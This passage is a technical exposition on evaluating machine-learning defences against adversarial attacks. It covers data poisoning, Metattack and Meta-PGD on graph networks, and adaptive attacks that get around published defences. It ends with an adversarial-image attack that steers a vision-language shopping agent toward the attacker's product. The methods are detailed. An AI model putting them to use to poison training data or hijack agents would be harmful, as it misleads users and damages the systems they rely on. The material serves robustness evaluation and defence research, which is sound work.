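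The results were similar for a network with 266,433 weights. Its test error rose to as much as 12 per cent with almost no penalty, but with tuned penalties the error stopped rising once the poison reached about 10 per cent. The attack started each training run from new random weights so the poison did not depend on a single initialisation. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano and colleagues extended the analysis to L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, and again found that tuning on trusted data reduced the damage.

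Fixing the penalty λ made this defence look too weak, whereas most evaluation errors make a defence look too strong. However, part of the improvement may come from a weaker attack, because λ keeps changing while the attacker searches. An evaluator could check this by tuning λ on data containing the poison computed for each fixed penalty, then training again. The experiments covered only small training sets and attacks on overall accuracy, so they provide little evidence about targeted poison.

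### Removing outliers before training

Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training, such as those far from the average of their class. According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, outlier filters have worked against attackers who do not take them into account. In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang proposed an attack that does, by adding the filter to the bilevel problem as a constraint. If *s* is the filter's outlier score and τ its threshold, the constraint takes the form

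$$\max_{u \in U} \; F\big(v^*(u)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(u_i) \le \tau \;\text{ for every poisoned point } u_i$$

The decision to keep or remove a point has no useful derivative, but the attacker does not need one, because the attack is restricted to points that pass the filter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that the resulting poison can bypass outlier detectors, but the algorithm needs too much computation for many practical settings.

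A filter can still force the attacker to use more poisoned points. In the line-fitting example without a penalty, a single point with a label of −9.9 reduces the slope to zero. If a filter rejects labels below −1, one poisoned point at *x* = 10 only reduces the slope to 0.45, and the attacker needs ten of them to reach zero. The stealthy 2026 attack on regression models also uses more points, each with a weaker effect.

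The constraint may also depend on the poison, because the defender often has to fit the filter to the contaminated data. Suppose the clean points average zero and the filter removes any point further than *r* from the average of the whole dataset. If 10 per cent of the data are poisoned points at position *p*, they move the average to 0.1*p* and are only 0.9*p* away from it, so they pass the filter if *p* is at most 1.11*r*. If they make up 30 per cent of the data, the limit rises to 1.43*r*. An attacker who computes the constraint from clean data alone would keep *p* within *r*, so an evaluator should include fitting the filter in the inner problem.

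### Metattack and poisoned graphs

Research on graphs includes a much broader test of defended training. In Cora ML, a standard dataset, each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation. The task is to predict the topic of every paper from its text, its citations and the known topics of a small share of the papers. A graph convolutional network (GCN), the usual model, mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. This mixing normally helps because about 80 per cent of the edges join papers on the same topic, but it also lets an attacker change predictions by adding or removing edges.

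Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced Metattack, which poisons the graph before training. The attacker trains a simplified GCN as a surrogate and works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps, starting from new random weights.
2. Backpropagate the attacker's loss through all 100 steps to every entry *a*ᵢⱼ of the adjacency matrix, which is 1 if nodes *i* and *j* are connected and 0 if they are not.
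3. Multiply each gradient by 1 − 2*a*ᵢⱼ. This reverses the sign for existing edges, because the attacker can only remove them.
4. Make the one permitted change with the highest score, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The attacker does not know the labels of the test nodes, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions in their place. The whole graph is both the training data and the input for the final predictions, so the gradient has a direct term and one that passes through training, as with DENT+.

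Zügner and Günnemann also tried several approximations to this gradient. The table shows the share of Cora ML test nodes that a GCN misclassified after each attack had changed 5 per cent of the edges.

| Attack | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
| Random changes that join different classes or separate nodes of the same class | 18.0% |
| Gradient of the direct term only | 17.2% |
| Sum of the direct gradients at every training step, using the known labels | 21.8% |
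| Full gradient through 100 steps, using the known labels | 22.0% |
| Full gradient through 100 steps, using predicted labels | 24.5% |

An attack that used only the direct term, which corresponds to *K* = 0 in truncated backpropagation, did worse than the random changes, although those relied on the true labels of all the nodes. In a further experiment, Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of the edges. Weights trained on the clean graph were 85 per cent accurate on that graph and 83 per cent accurate on the poisoned one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph were only about 50 per cent accurate, even on the clean graph. Most of the damage therefore comes from training on the poisoned graph, and the direct term did poorly because it ignores this effect.

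Summing the direct gradients along the training path recovers much of the effect without second derivatives or stored weights. This method samples the training process at many points, but it treats the weights at each step as constants, so the sum is not a truncated hypergradient.

Shortening the surrogate's training from 100 steps to ten made the attack with predicted labels stronger on Cora ML, where the GCN's error rose to 29.7 per cent, but weaker on Citeseer, another citation graph, where the error fell from 34.6 to 29.9 per cent. An evaluator should therefore try several training lengths.

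### Meta-PGD

Metattack never reconsiders an edge for its effect on the whole set of changes, since it picks one change at a time. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, introduced Meta-PGD, which optimises all the changes together. It allows the entries of the adjacency matrix *A* to take any value between 0 and 1, and treats the size of each change as the probability of flipping that edge. The update for the matrix of changes *P* is

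$$P \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\Big(P + \alpha\, \nabla_P\, F\big(A + P,\; v_T(A + P)\big)\Big)$$

where *v*_T is the set of weights that training on the altered graph produces. The gradient passes through the unrolled training, and the projection keeps the expected number of flipped edges within the budget. At the end, the attacker draws 100 ordinary graphs from these probabilities and keeps the one with the highest loss.

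Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, but not against every defence. Both usually did better than transferring a graph from an evasion attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that Metattack was usually stronger when they trained the surrogate with plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser.

### Seven graph defences compared

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. They used global attacks, which aim to misclassify as many test nodes as possible, and local attacks, which target one node at a time. They tried each kind as both evasion and poisoning.

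The score for a global attack is based on a plot of accuracy against the number of changed edges. It measures the area between the attacked model's curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph, up to the point where the two cross. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to discard the graph. The area is scaled so that 0 means no advantage over ignoring the graph and 1 means perfect accuracy. The table gives this score on Cora ML for the strongest attack designed for the undefended GCN and the strongest designed for each defence.

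| Defence | Method | Poisoning, GCN attack | Poisoning, own attack | Evasion, GCN attack | Evasion, own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | Averages over neighbours | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the adjacency matrix | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph during training | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
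| GRAND | Trains for consistent predictions when random features are missing | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GNNGuard | Reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | Represents features as distributions and trusts uncertain ones less | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Gives outlying neighbours less weight | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

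Every defence appears to improve on the GCN when the attacker transfers a graph designed to attack the GCN. When the attack is designed for the defence itself, almost all of the improvement against poisoning disappears. GRAND scores 0.13 and the undefended GCN 0.12, a difference too small to mean much. GNNGuard scores highest against transferred poisoning but slightly below the undefended GCN when the attack is designed for GNNGuard. Soft-Median-GDC keeps a clear advantage against evasion (0.29 compared with 0.21) but none against poisoning.

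The poisoned graph designed for ProGNN reduced the undefended GCN's score to 0.10, lower than the attack designed for the GCN itself did. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC may therefore keep an advantage of 0.02 or 0.03 over it against poisoning. GRAND did better on Citeseer, which suggests that the dataset can affect the ranking.

SVD-GCN was the weakest defence. Its accuracy fell to 24 per cent after poisoning that changed 2.5 per cent of the edges, and to 9 per cent after evasion that changed 5 per cent. The other defences had more than 70 per cent accuracy under the same limits on changed edges.

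Most defences also gave little or no improvement against local attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues targeted 120 nodes in each of five random splits of the data and let the attacker change up to twice as many edges as the target had. Within that limit, the attacks made the models misclassify almost every target. The most effective method was usually to try each possible edge change around the target, keep the most damaging one and repeat. For local poisoning, they only transferred graphs from evasion attacks and did not differentiate through training, so stronger local poisoning attacks may exist.

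Across all the settings, attacks that took the defence into account lowered the robustness scores by 40 per cent on average, compared with attacks on an ordinary GCN. The comparison favoured the defences, because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned most of them to withstand the new attacks, and several researchers had already spent years developing attacks for the undefended GCN. The measured scores may therefore overstate the robustness of the defences more than that of the GCN.

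Both main datasets are small, with fewer than 2,500 nodes each. In a test on a citation graph of about 170,000 papers, a filter similar to Jaccard-GCN partly withstood transferred attacks but did slightly worse than an undefended GCN against an adaptive attack. That test used one random seed, and its poisoning attack did not differentiate through training.

### Getting a gradient past the defence

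SVD-GCN computes the singular value decomposition of the graph's adjacency matrix, which splits the matrix into simple connection patterns of decreasing strength, and keeps only the strongest. The defence is based on the observation that an existing attack mostly disturbed the weak patterns. However, an attacker who knows about the filter can choose edges that survive it.

The difficulty is that the gradient of the decomposition is unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the filter during the attack with a stand-in that keeps the clean graph's decomposition fixed:

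$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_{ii} + Q_{jj}\big)$$

LRA is the low-rank approximation that the filter produces, δ*A* is the attacker's change, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. *Q* is the projection onto the patterns that the filter keeps, so *Q*ᵢᵢ measures how well the filter preserves a change at node *i*. If *Q*ᵢᵢ is 0.9 for one node and 0.7 for another, the stand-in keeps 80 per cent of a new edge between them. If both values are 0.02, it keeps 2 per cent, and the attacker should use the budget on other edges.

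As expected, the attack joined nodes with many connections. The affected nodes had about 20 neighbours on average, compared with two in attacks on the GCN. SVD-GCN's inventors had also tried an attack that took the filter into account, but it did much less damage, even though it could make changes that are impossible in an ordinary graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about three days to find the stand-in, but only half an hour to find a working attack on Jaccard-GCN.

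Other defences required smaller changes to the attack. GNNGuard removes edges between nodes whose features are too dissimilar, which can leave the attacker with no gradient for edges that might become useful later. Mujkanovic and colleagues moved this filter in the computation so that it no longer blocked the gradient. GRAND draws new random features throughout training, which made Meta-PGD's search very noisy, so they reused the same random seed at every attack step. They also started the search from a poisoned graph that had worked against ProGNN, as starting from the GCN's poisoned graph was not enough.

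### ProGNN step by step

ProGNN has the most complicated inner loop of the seven defences, because it learns a graph as well as a model. The learned graph *S* starts as the graph the defender received, *A*, which may be poisoned. The defender trains a GCN on *S* and, at regular intervals, also updates *S* in four steps:

1. Take a gradient step that lowers the classification loss, keeps *S* close to *A*, and discourages edges between nodes with dissimilar features.
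2. Compute the singular value decomposition of *S* and reduce every singular value by a fixed amount, setting any that would become negative to zero.
3. Reduce the size of every entry by a fixed amount in the same way, so that weak edges disappear.
4. Clip all the entries to the range from 0 to 1.

The second step comes from a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The designers expected clean graphs to consist of a few strong patterns, so the penalty is meant to remove edges that do not fit them. The singular value decomposition makes training very slow, and Mujkanovic and colleagues treat the penalty as non-differentiable.

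In the notation used for other defences, the inner variable *v* contains both the GCN's weights and *S*. The attacker's graph *A* enters at the start and again at every update of *S*, because the first step pulls *S* back towards *A*. An attacker who differentiates only through the GCN's updates would therefore miss how the defender changes the graph in response to the poison.

Mujkanovic and colleagues first tried an evasion attack, using PGD against a trained ProGNN, and then trained a new ProGNN on the resulting graph. The poisoned graph worked only if the new model used the same random seed as the old one. They solved this by training several models with different seeds and choosing one at random for each PGD step, so that the attack could not rely on one training run. Leaving out the nuclear-norm penalty made these models much faster to train and did not weaken the attack.

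Mujkanovic and colleagues then used Meta-PGD, backpropagating through ProGNN's training without the nuclear-norm penalty. The search soon stalled, so they started it from a strong poisoned graph that Meta-PGD had found for the undefended GCN. PGD also sometimes failed to reach a high loss, and random restarts helped. They report that the attack needed all of these measures to succeed.

For the final score, they restored the nuclear-norm penalty and trained the complete defence on the poisoned graph. Removing the penalty during the search could therefore have weakened the attack, but it could not have made ProGNN look weaker than it is. ProGNN scored 0.10 on this graph and 0.14 on the graph designed to attack the GCN, while the undefended GCN scored 0.12 under its own attack. The penalty made the defence harder to attack with gradients but did not provide the robustness its designers had hoped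 for.

### Adversarial training against poison

Adversarial training is a plausible defence against poison because it already prepares the model for altered data. When the graph *Ã* is already poisoned, the defender's problem is

$$\min_v \; \max_{A' \in \Phi(\tilde{A})} \; L(v, A')$$

where Φ(*Ã*) is the set of graphs that the defender can reach from *Ã* by changing a limited number of edges.

If this limit is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the set includes the clean graph. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the loss on the clean graph, so if the defender makes the worst-case loss small, the clean-graph loss is small too. This guarantee covers only the labelled training nodes, and an attacker could respond by choosing poison that keeps the worst-case loss high. If the defender's limit is smaller than the attacker's budget, the guarantee no longer holds. For example,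 if the attacker added 250 edges and the defender's simulated attack can change only 100, every graph used in training still contains at least 150 malicious edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that adversarial training could even reinforce the poison.

They left adversarial training out of their study partly for this reason and partly because attacking it takes a lot of computation. The attacker's problem has a third level, because the defender simulates an attack at every update. If training takes 100 updates with ten simulated attack steps each, a full hypergradient must pass through 1,000 attack steps as well as the updates. Meta-PGD needs a new hypergradient at every outer step. An evaluator could save most of this work by treating the simulated changes as constants in the backward pass, but would then have to run the complete adversarial training on the poisoned graph to measure the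 result.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also question whether adversarial training had helped against changed edges at all, because the reported gains came from additions such as training on the model's own predictions. Evasion tests can also be misleading when the training graph includes the clean test nodes and their edges. A model that memorised this graph could be unaffected by any later change and appear perfectly robust. Adding the test nodes only after training would remove this advantage.

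## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on a defence's true robust accuracy, so an evaluator needs evidence that a better attack would not lower the measured figure much further. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for this purpose, which Croce and colleagues later extended to defences that optimise at test time. A failed check points to a fault in the attack, but Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because an ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

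The order below is practical, because a mistake in the gradient makes most of the later results meaningless.

| Check | Sign that the attack is too weak |
|---|---|
| Compare the gradient with finite differences, and with plain backpropagation on a short loop | The values disagree |
| Increase *K*, the number of inner steps in the backward pass | Robust accuracy keeps falling |
| Try transferred images and label-only attacks | They succeed on images where the main attack fails |
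| Add steps, restarts and random draws | Robust accuracy keeps falling |
| Allow a far larger perturbation | Accuracy stays well above zero or random guessing |
| Score the saved images on the unmodified defence with fresh randomness | The score differs from the one recorded during the attack |

### The gradient

A gradient predicts how the loss changes when the image moves slightly, and an evaluator can measure that change directly. They choose a random direction *d* and a small distance *h*, run the whole defence on two shifted images, and compare the result with the computed hypergradient *g*:

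$$\frac{F(x + hd) - F(x - hd)}{2h} \;\approx\; g^{\top} d$$

*F* is the attacker's loss after the defence has run. Both runs must use the same random draws.

The one-number purifier removes a tenth of the distance to a clean value at each step. With a clean value of 0, an input of 1 and *h* = 0.01, two steps turn the shifted inputs, 1.01 and 0.99, into 0.8181 and 0.8019, so the slope is 0.81. If the software has dropped the second derivatives, backpropagation returns 1 instead. A computed gradient of exactly zero often means that the evaluator has cut the path from the image to the loss.

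Finite differences are imprecise in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a checkpointed attack needs a second test. The evaluator shortens the loop until plain backpropagation fits in memory, then compares its gradient with the checkpointed one. Du and colleagues found that the two agreed to within about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. This test can't replace finite differences, because dropped second derivatives would distort both gradients equally.

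A correct gradient may still be useless to the attack. If the defence takes sign steps, a check with a very small *h* will usually agree with a gradient that ignores the defender's response. The evaluator should repeat the measurement with *h* close to the attack's step size, such as 2/255. If the slope over that distance has little relation to the gradient, PGD needs one of the substitutes described earlier.

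### The number of steps in the backward pass

An evaluator who truncates the backward pass should keep doubling *K* until robust accuracy stops falling. On the smooth energy model, Du and colleagues tested only the two extremes, the identity gradient (*K* = 0) and all 1,500 steps. The attack was much stronger with the full gradient, but their results do not show how many steps it needs.

Robust accuracy can also level off before *K* is large enough. In the first two-pixel example, PGD would take the same wrong step for every *K* from 1 to 13, and the right one from *K* = 14. Running the attack with the full gradient on a few dozen images guards against choosing too small a *K*.

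### Transferred images and label-only attacks

An attacker who can differentiate through the defence has more information than one who transfers images from another model or only sees labels, and should do better. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because their average success rates can be similar even when the weaker attack breaks many images that the stronger one doesn't. Croce and colleagues also treat it as a warning when an adaptive attack does no better than a non-adaptive one, as happened in the original papers on AID-purifier and the purifier by Mao and colleagues.

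The transfer test itself can fail because AutoAttack returns an image unmodified when it cannot fool the network it is attacking. This had already spoiled the test of SODEF, and it also affected the test of Mao and colleagues' purifier. The undefended network there has a robust accuracy of about 59 per cent, so well over half of the images in the transfer test were unmodified. The purifier scored 67.0 per cent when Croce and colleagues repeated this test, and 63.9 per cent when they used APGD and kept its worst-case images, including those that had not fooled the undefended network.

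The error was visible in the original results. Mao and colleagues reported 67.79 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.64 per cent under 50 steps of PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger of the two. An evaluator can avoid the problem by saving the highest-loss image from every run. Croce and colleagues also suggest transferring images from other networks, such as those in RobustBench.

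Comparing attack images computed on different networks can also reveal a fault. ATLD+ withstood images computed on its own underlying network better than images computed on another adversarially trained network, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The underlying network's gradients were unreliable. That network's robust accuracy was 65.40 per cent under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack but 7.7 per cent under APGD.

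Before using a label-only attack to test a defence, an evaluator should confirm that the attack breaks the undefended network. Alfarra and colleagues reported 86.0 per cent accuracy under such attacks both with and without their Anti-Adversaries defence, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0 per cent. APGD reduced the same undefended network to 63.7 per cent, so the label-only attacks had barely worked on either version. Even an attack that breaks the undefended network may be weak against a randomised defence, since Carlini and colleagues note that existing gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomised models.

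### Steps, restarts and random draws

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) includes an example of an attack that has converged. One adversarially trained network kept 63.48 per cent accuracy under a single gradient step, 58.09 per cent under 20 steps of PGD, and 57.74 per cent under both 100 and 500 steps. More steps along the same gradient would probably not lower the accuracy further.

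An attack with a poor gradient or the wrong loss also levels off eventually, so levelling off doesn't show that the attack was strong enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used a loss that an attack could maximise without fooling the defence. The reconstruction loss in DiffAttack could have this problem. The evaluator can check whether the defence misclassifies the images with the highest loss.

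For a randomised defence, the evaluator should also increase the number of random draws per gradient. Fixing the draws and revealing them to the attacker helps too. If the attack still fails, randomness is not the obstacle, and the evaluator should recheck the gradient or the loss.

### A far larger perturbation limit

If the perturbation limit is large enough, an attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy has to collapse. *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020) reports the following results for 100 steps of PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

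| Limit, in 255ths | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.90% | 63.53% | 36.69% | 7.01% | 0.22% | 0% |

If accuracy levels off far above zero, or rises as it did for ATAC, the attack is failing at the large limit and has probably failed at the small one too. But accuracy falling to zero at the large limit doesn't show that the attack was strong enough at 8/255, because a crude attack can succeed when it is allowed to change almost everything and still miss the subtle changes that would work at the smaller limit.

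### Fresh scores on the real defence

The last step is to save the adversarial images and run them through the defence exactly as its designers specified it, without any of the shortcuts used in the search. Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to score saved images on the energy model, compared with 13 minutes to repeat the attack, so there is little reason to skip this step.

Fresh randomness matters because an attack that takes many steps can succeed by chance. Suppose a defence labels an image correctly 90 per cent of the time, whatever the attacker does, and the attack stops at the first error in 100 steps. If the draws are independent, the attack will almost certainly record a success, since the probability of 100 correct labels in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. On a fresh draw, the saved image will still get the correct label 90 per cent of the time.

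The final score should use the most damaging attack for each image, rather than the single attack that gives the lowest average accuracy. With a randomised defence, the evaluator should choose that attack using one set of random draws and score it using another. Otherwise, draws that happen to favour an attack will affect both the choice and the score.

### Purifiers for a web-shopping agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports most of these checks. It studies an agent that looks at a rendered shop page with five products and chooses the one a user asked for. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that reads images and text. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change, to make the agent choose it.

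Two of the defences add noise to the page and remove it with a diffusion model. DC-4 adds more noise in the areas that produce the strongest activity in the agent's vision network, while G@0.2 uses one noise level everywhere. JPEG-60 compresses the page. The table gives accuracy on 60 pages, first when the attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence, and then when the attacker optimises through the defence as well.

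| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4⁺, with more noise outside the selected areas | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| G@0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG-60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |

The adaptive attack ran for 60 steps and, for the purifiers, used checkpointing to pass exact gradients through every denoising step. When Lin and colleagues rescored the purifiers with 32 fresh draws, the results changed by at most 2.6 points. They then continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart with APGD. DC-4 lost 2.5 points, but G@0.2 lost 15 (95 per cent interval 2.5 to 30). Using eight random draws per step instead of two made no further difference to G@0.2.

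The attack on G@0.2 had therefore not converged after 60 steps, and the result at 180 steps doesn't show whether it has converged now. A run of 360 steps would help to settle this. The restart and the extra steps were also added together, so it is unclear which one mattered. DC-4's smaller loss is more reassuring, though a stuck attack would produce the same result. Lin and colleagues report these checks only for DC-4 and G@0.2, not for DC-4⁺, which has the highest score.

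Before the extension, accuracy on the 20 pages was 97.5 per cent for DC-4 and 95.0 per cent for G@0.2, far above the averages for all 60 pages. The 20 may have been mostly pages that the attack had failed to break, or the check may have left out some of the perturbations used for the main score. In the first case, the 15-point loss would reduce G@0.2's overall accuracy from 50.8 to about 43 per cent.

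The test with a larger limit is also ambiguous. At 128/255, accuracy was still 30 per cent for DC-4 and 35 per cent for G@0.2. An agent choosing at random would be right 20 per cent of the time, but a perfect attack would reduce accuracy to zero, because the agent would always choose the attacker's product. The test used only ten pages, so a measured accuracy of 30 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent.

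The attacker also controls only one wrong product's photograph, so they cannot turn the whole page grey, and the right product remains visible. Blanking a wrong product's photograph left the undefended agent with 93.5 per cent accuracy, so the attacker has to make the photograph they control resemble the requested product. That may be impossible on some pages even at 128/255.

An evaluator could check by hand whether the gradient attack missed images that would have worked. For each page where the attack failed, they could take a real photograph of the requested product and alter the wrong product's photograph to be as close to it as the limit allows. If the agent then chose the wrong product, the attack missed a successful image. If it didn't, a successful image might still exist.

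### An example report

The numbers in this example are invented. A purifier takes 40 smooth gradient steps, uses no randomness, and passes its output to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers claim 68 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The evaluator tests 1,000 images, confirms the gradient with finite differences, and scores every saved image on the full 40-step defence.

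| Model and attack | Images still classified correctly, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Undefended classifier, AutoAttack | 560 |
| Purifier, truncated gradient, *K* = 5 | 680 |
| Purifier, truncated gradient, *K* = 20 | 620 |
| Purifier, full gradient, 100 steps | 610 |
| Purifier, full gradient, 400 steps and five restarts | 605 |
| Purifier, highest-loss images transferred from the classifier | 585 |
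| Purifier, most damaging of these attacks for each image | 545 |

The designers' figure matches the result of the truncated attack with *K* = 5. That result falls as *K* grows, so truncation explains part of the claim. The full gradient has nearly converged, but the transfer attack breaks more images, which should not happen if the full-gradient attack is working well. Transfer breaks 60 images that the longer full-gradient attack misses, and misses 40 that the full-gradient attack breaks.

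The gradient is correct, so the problem is probably the search. The purifier may flatten the loss around the original image, so that PGD has no useful direction at the start. The evaluator therefore starts the full-gradient attack from the transferred images instead of from random points. After this attack, 515 images are still classified correctly. Counting only the images that withstand every attack lowers the number to 510.

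The evaluator can now conclude that robust accuracy on these images is at most 51.0 per cent, which refutes the claim of 68 per cent. The true figure may be lower, because the last change to the attack reduced the measured accuracy by 3.5 points and another change might reduce it further.

It is harder to tell whether the purifier does harm. Suppose that 80 images survive only without the purifier and 30 survive only with it. The difference of 50 images is five percentage points, with a standard error of about one point, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error. But the count of 560 for the undefended classifier is also an upper bound, and a better attack on that classifier could narrow the gap. The purifier probably does reduce robustness, because AutoAttack is usually reliable on adversarially trained static networks, but it is safer to conclude only that the tests found no benefit.

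If the attack with *K* = 5 had done more damage than the attack with the full gradient, the evaluator should have suspected exploding gradients or a mistake in the early part of the backward pass.

### Are white-box attackers realistic?

All these checks help an attacker who has the defence's code, its weights and plenty of computing time. Defenders can object that few real attackers have all three, as Alfarra and colleagues did for Anti-Adversaries. Carlini and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that even the popular example of altered road signs may matter little in practice because attackers have little financial reason to alter them.

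The main reply is that white-box tests concern the worst case. Within the same perturbation limit, a defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every attacker who knows less, whereas withstanding a weak attacker is no evidence that it would withstand a strong one. Worst-case tests are useful even when nobody is attacking. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search may find it quickly.

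This argument applies to the true worst-case accuracy, but an evaluation can only give an upper bound on it. A defence with a measured white-box accuracy of 51 per cent may do worse against real attackers, since one of them may find a better method. The objection that white-box figures are too pessimistic therefore overlooks that they often overstate robustness.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace the secret after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random draws can meet both conditions. The existence of a purifier, or the general method it uses, is much harder to keep secret or replace.

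Lin and colleagues' results show that an attacker may need to know little about the defence. In a second task, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. When defended by JPEG compression at quality 20, the agent was 66.9 per cent accurate against a set of attacks that included one prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. Adding an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 reduced accuracy to 57.1 per cent, although the attacker still did not know which defence the agent used.

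The accuracy against an uninformed attacker is still useful to an operator who faces many careless attackers and few skilled ones. Carlini and colleagues agree that evaluators should attack a defence within its stated threat model, but they see no justification for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence. That assumption is unsafe for a shop agent, for example, because its model is public and any seller can upload a photograph. A seller who learns that the agent uses JPEG-60 can reduce its accuracy from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent.
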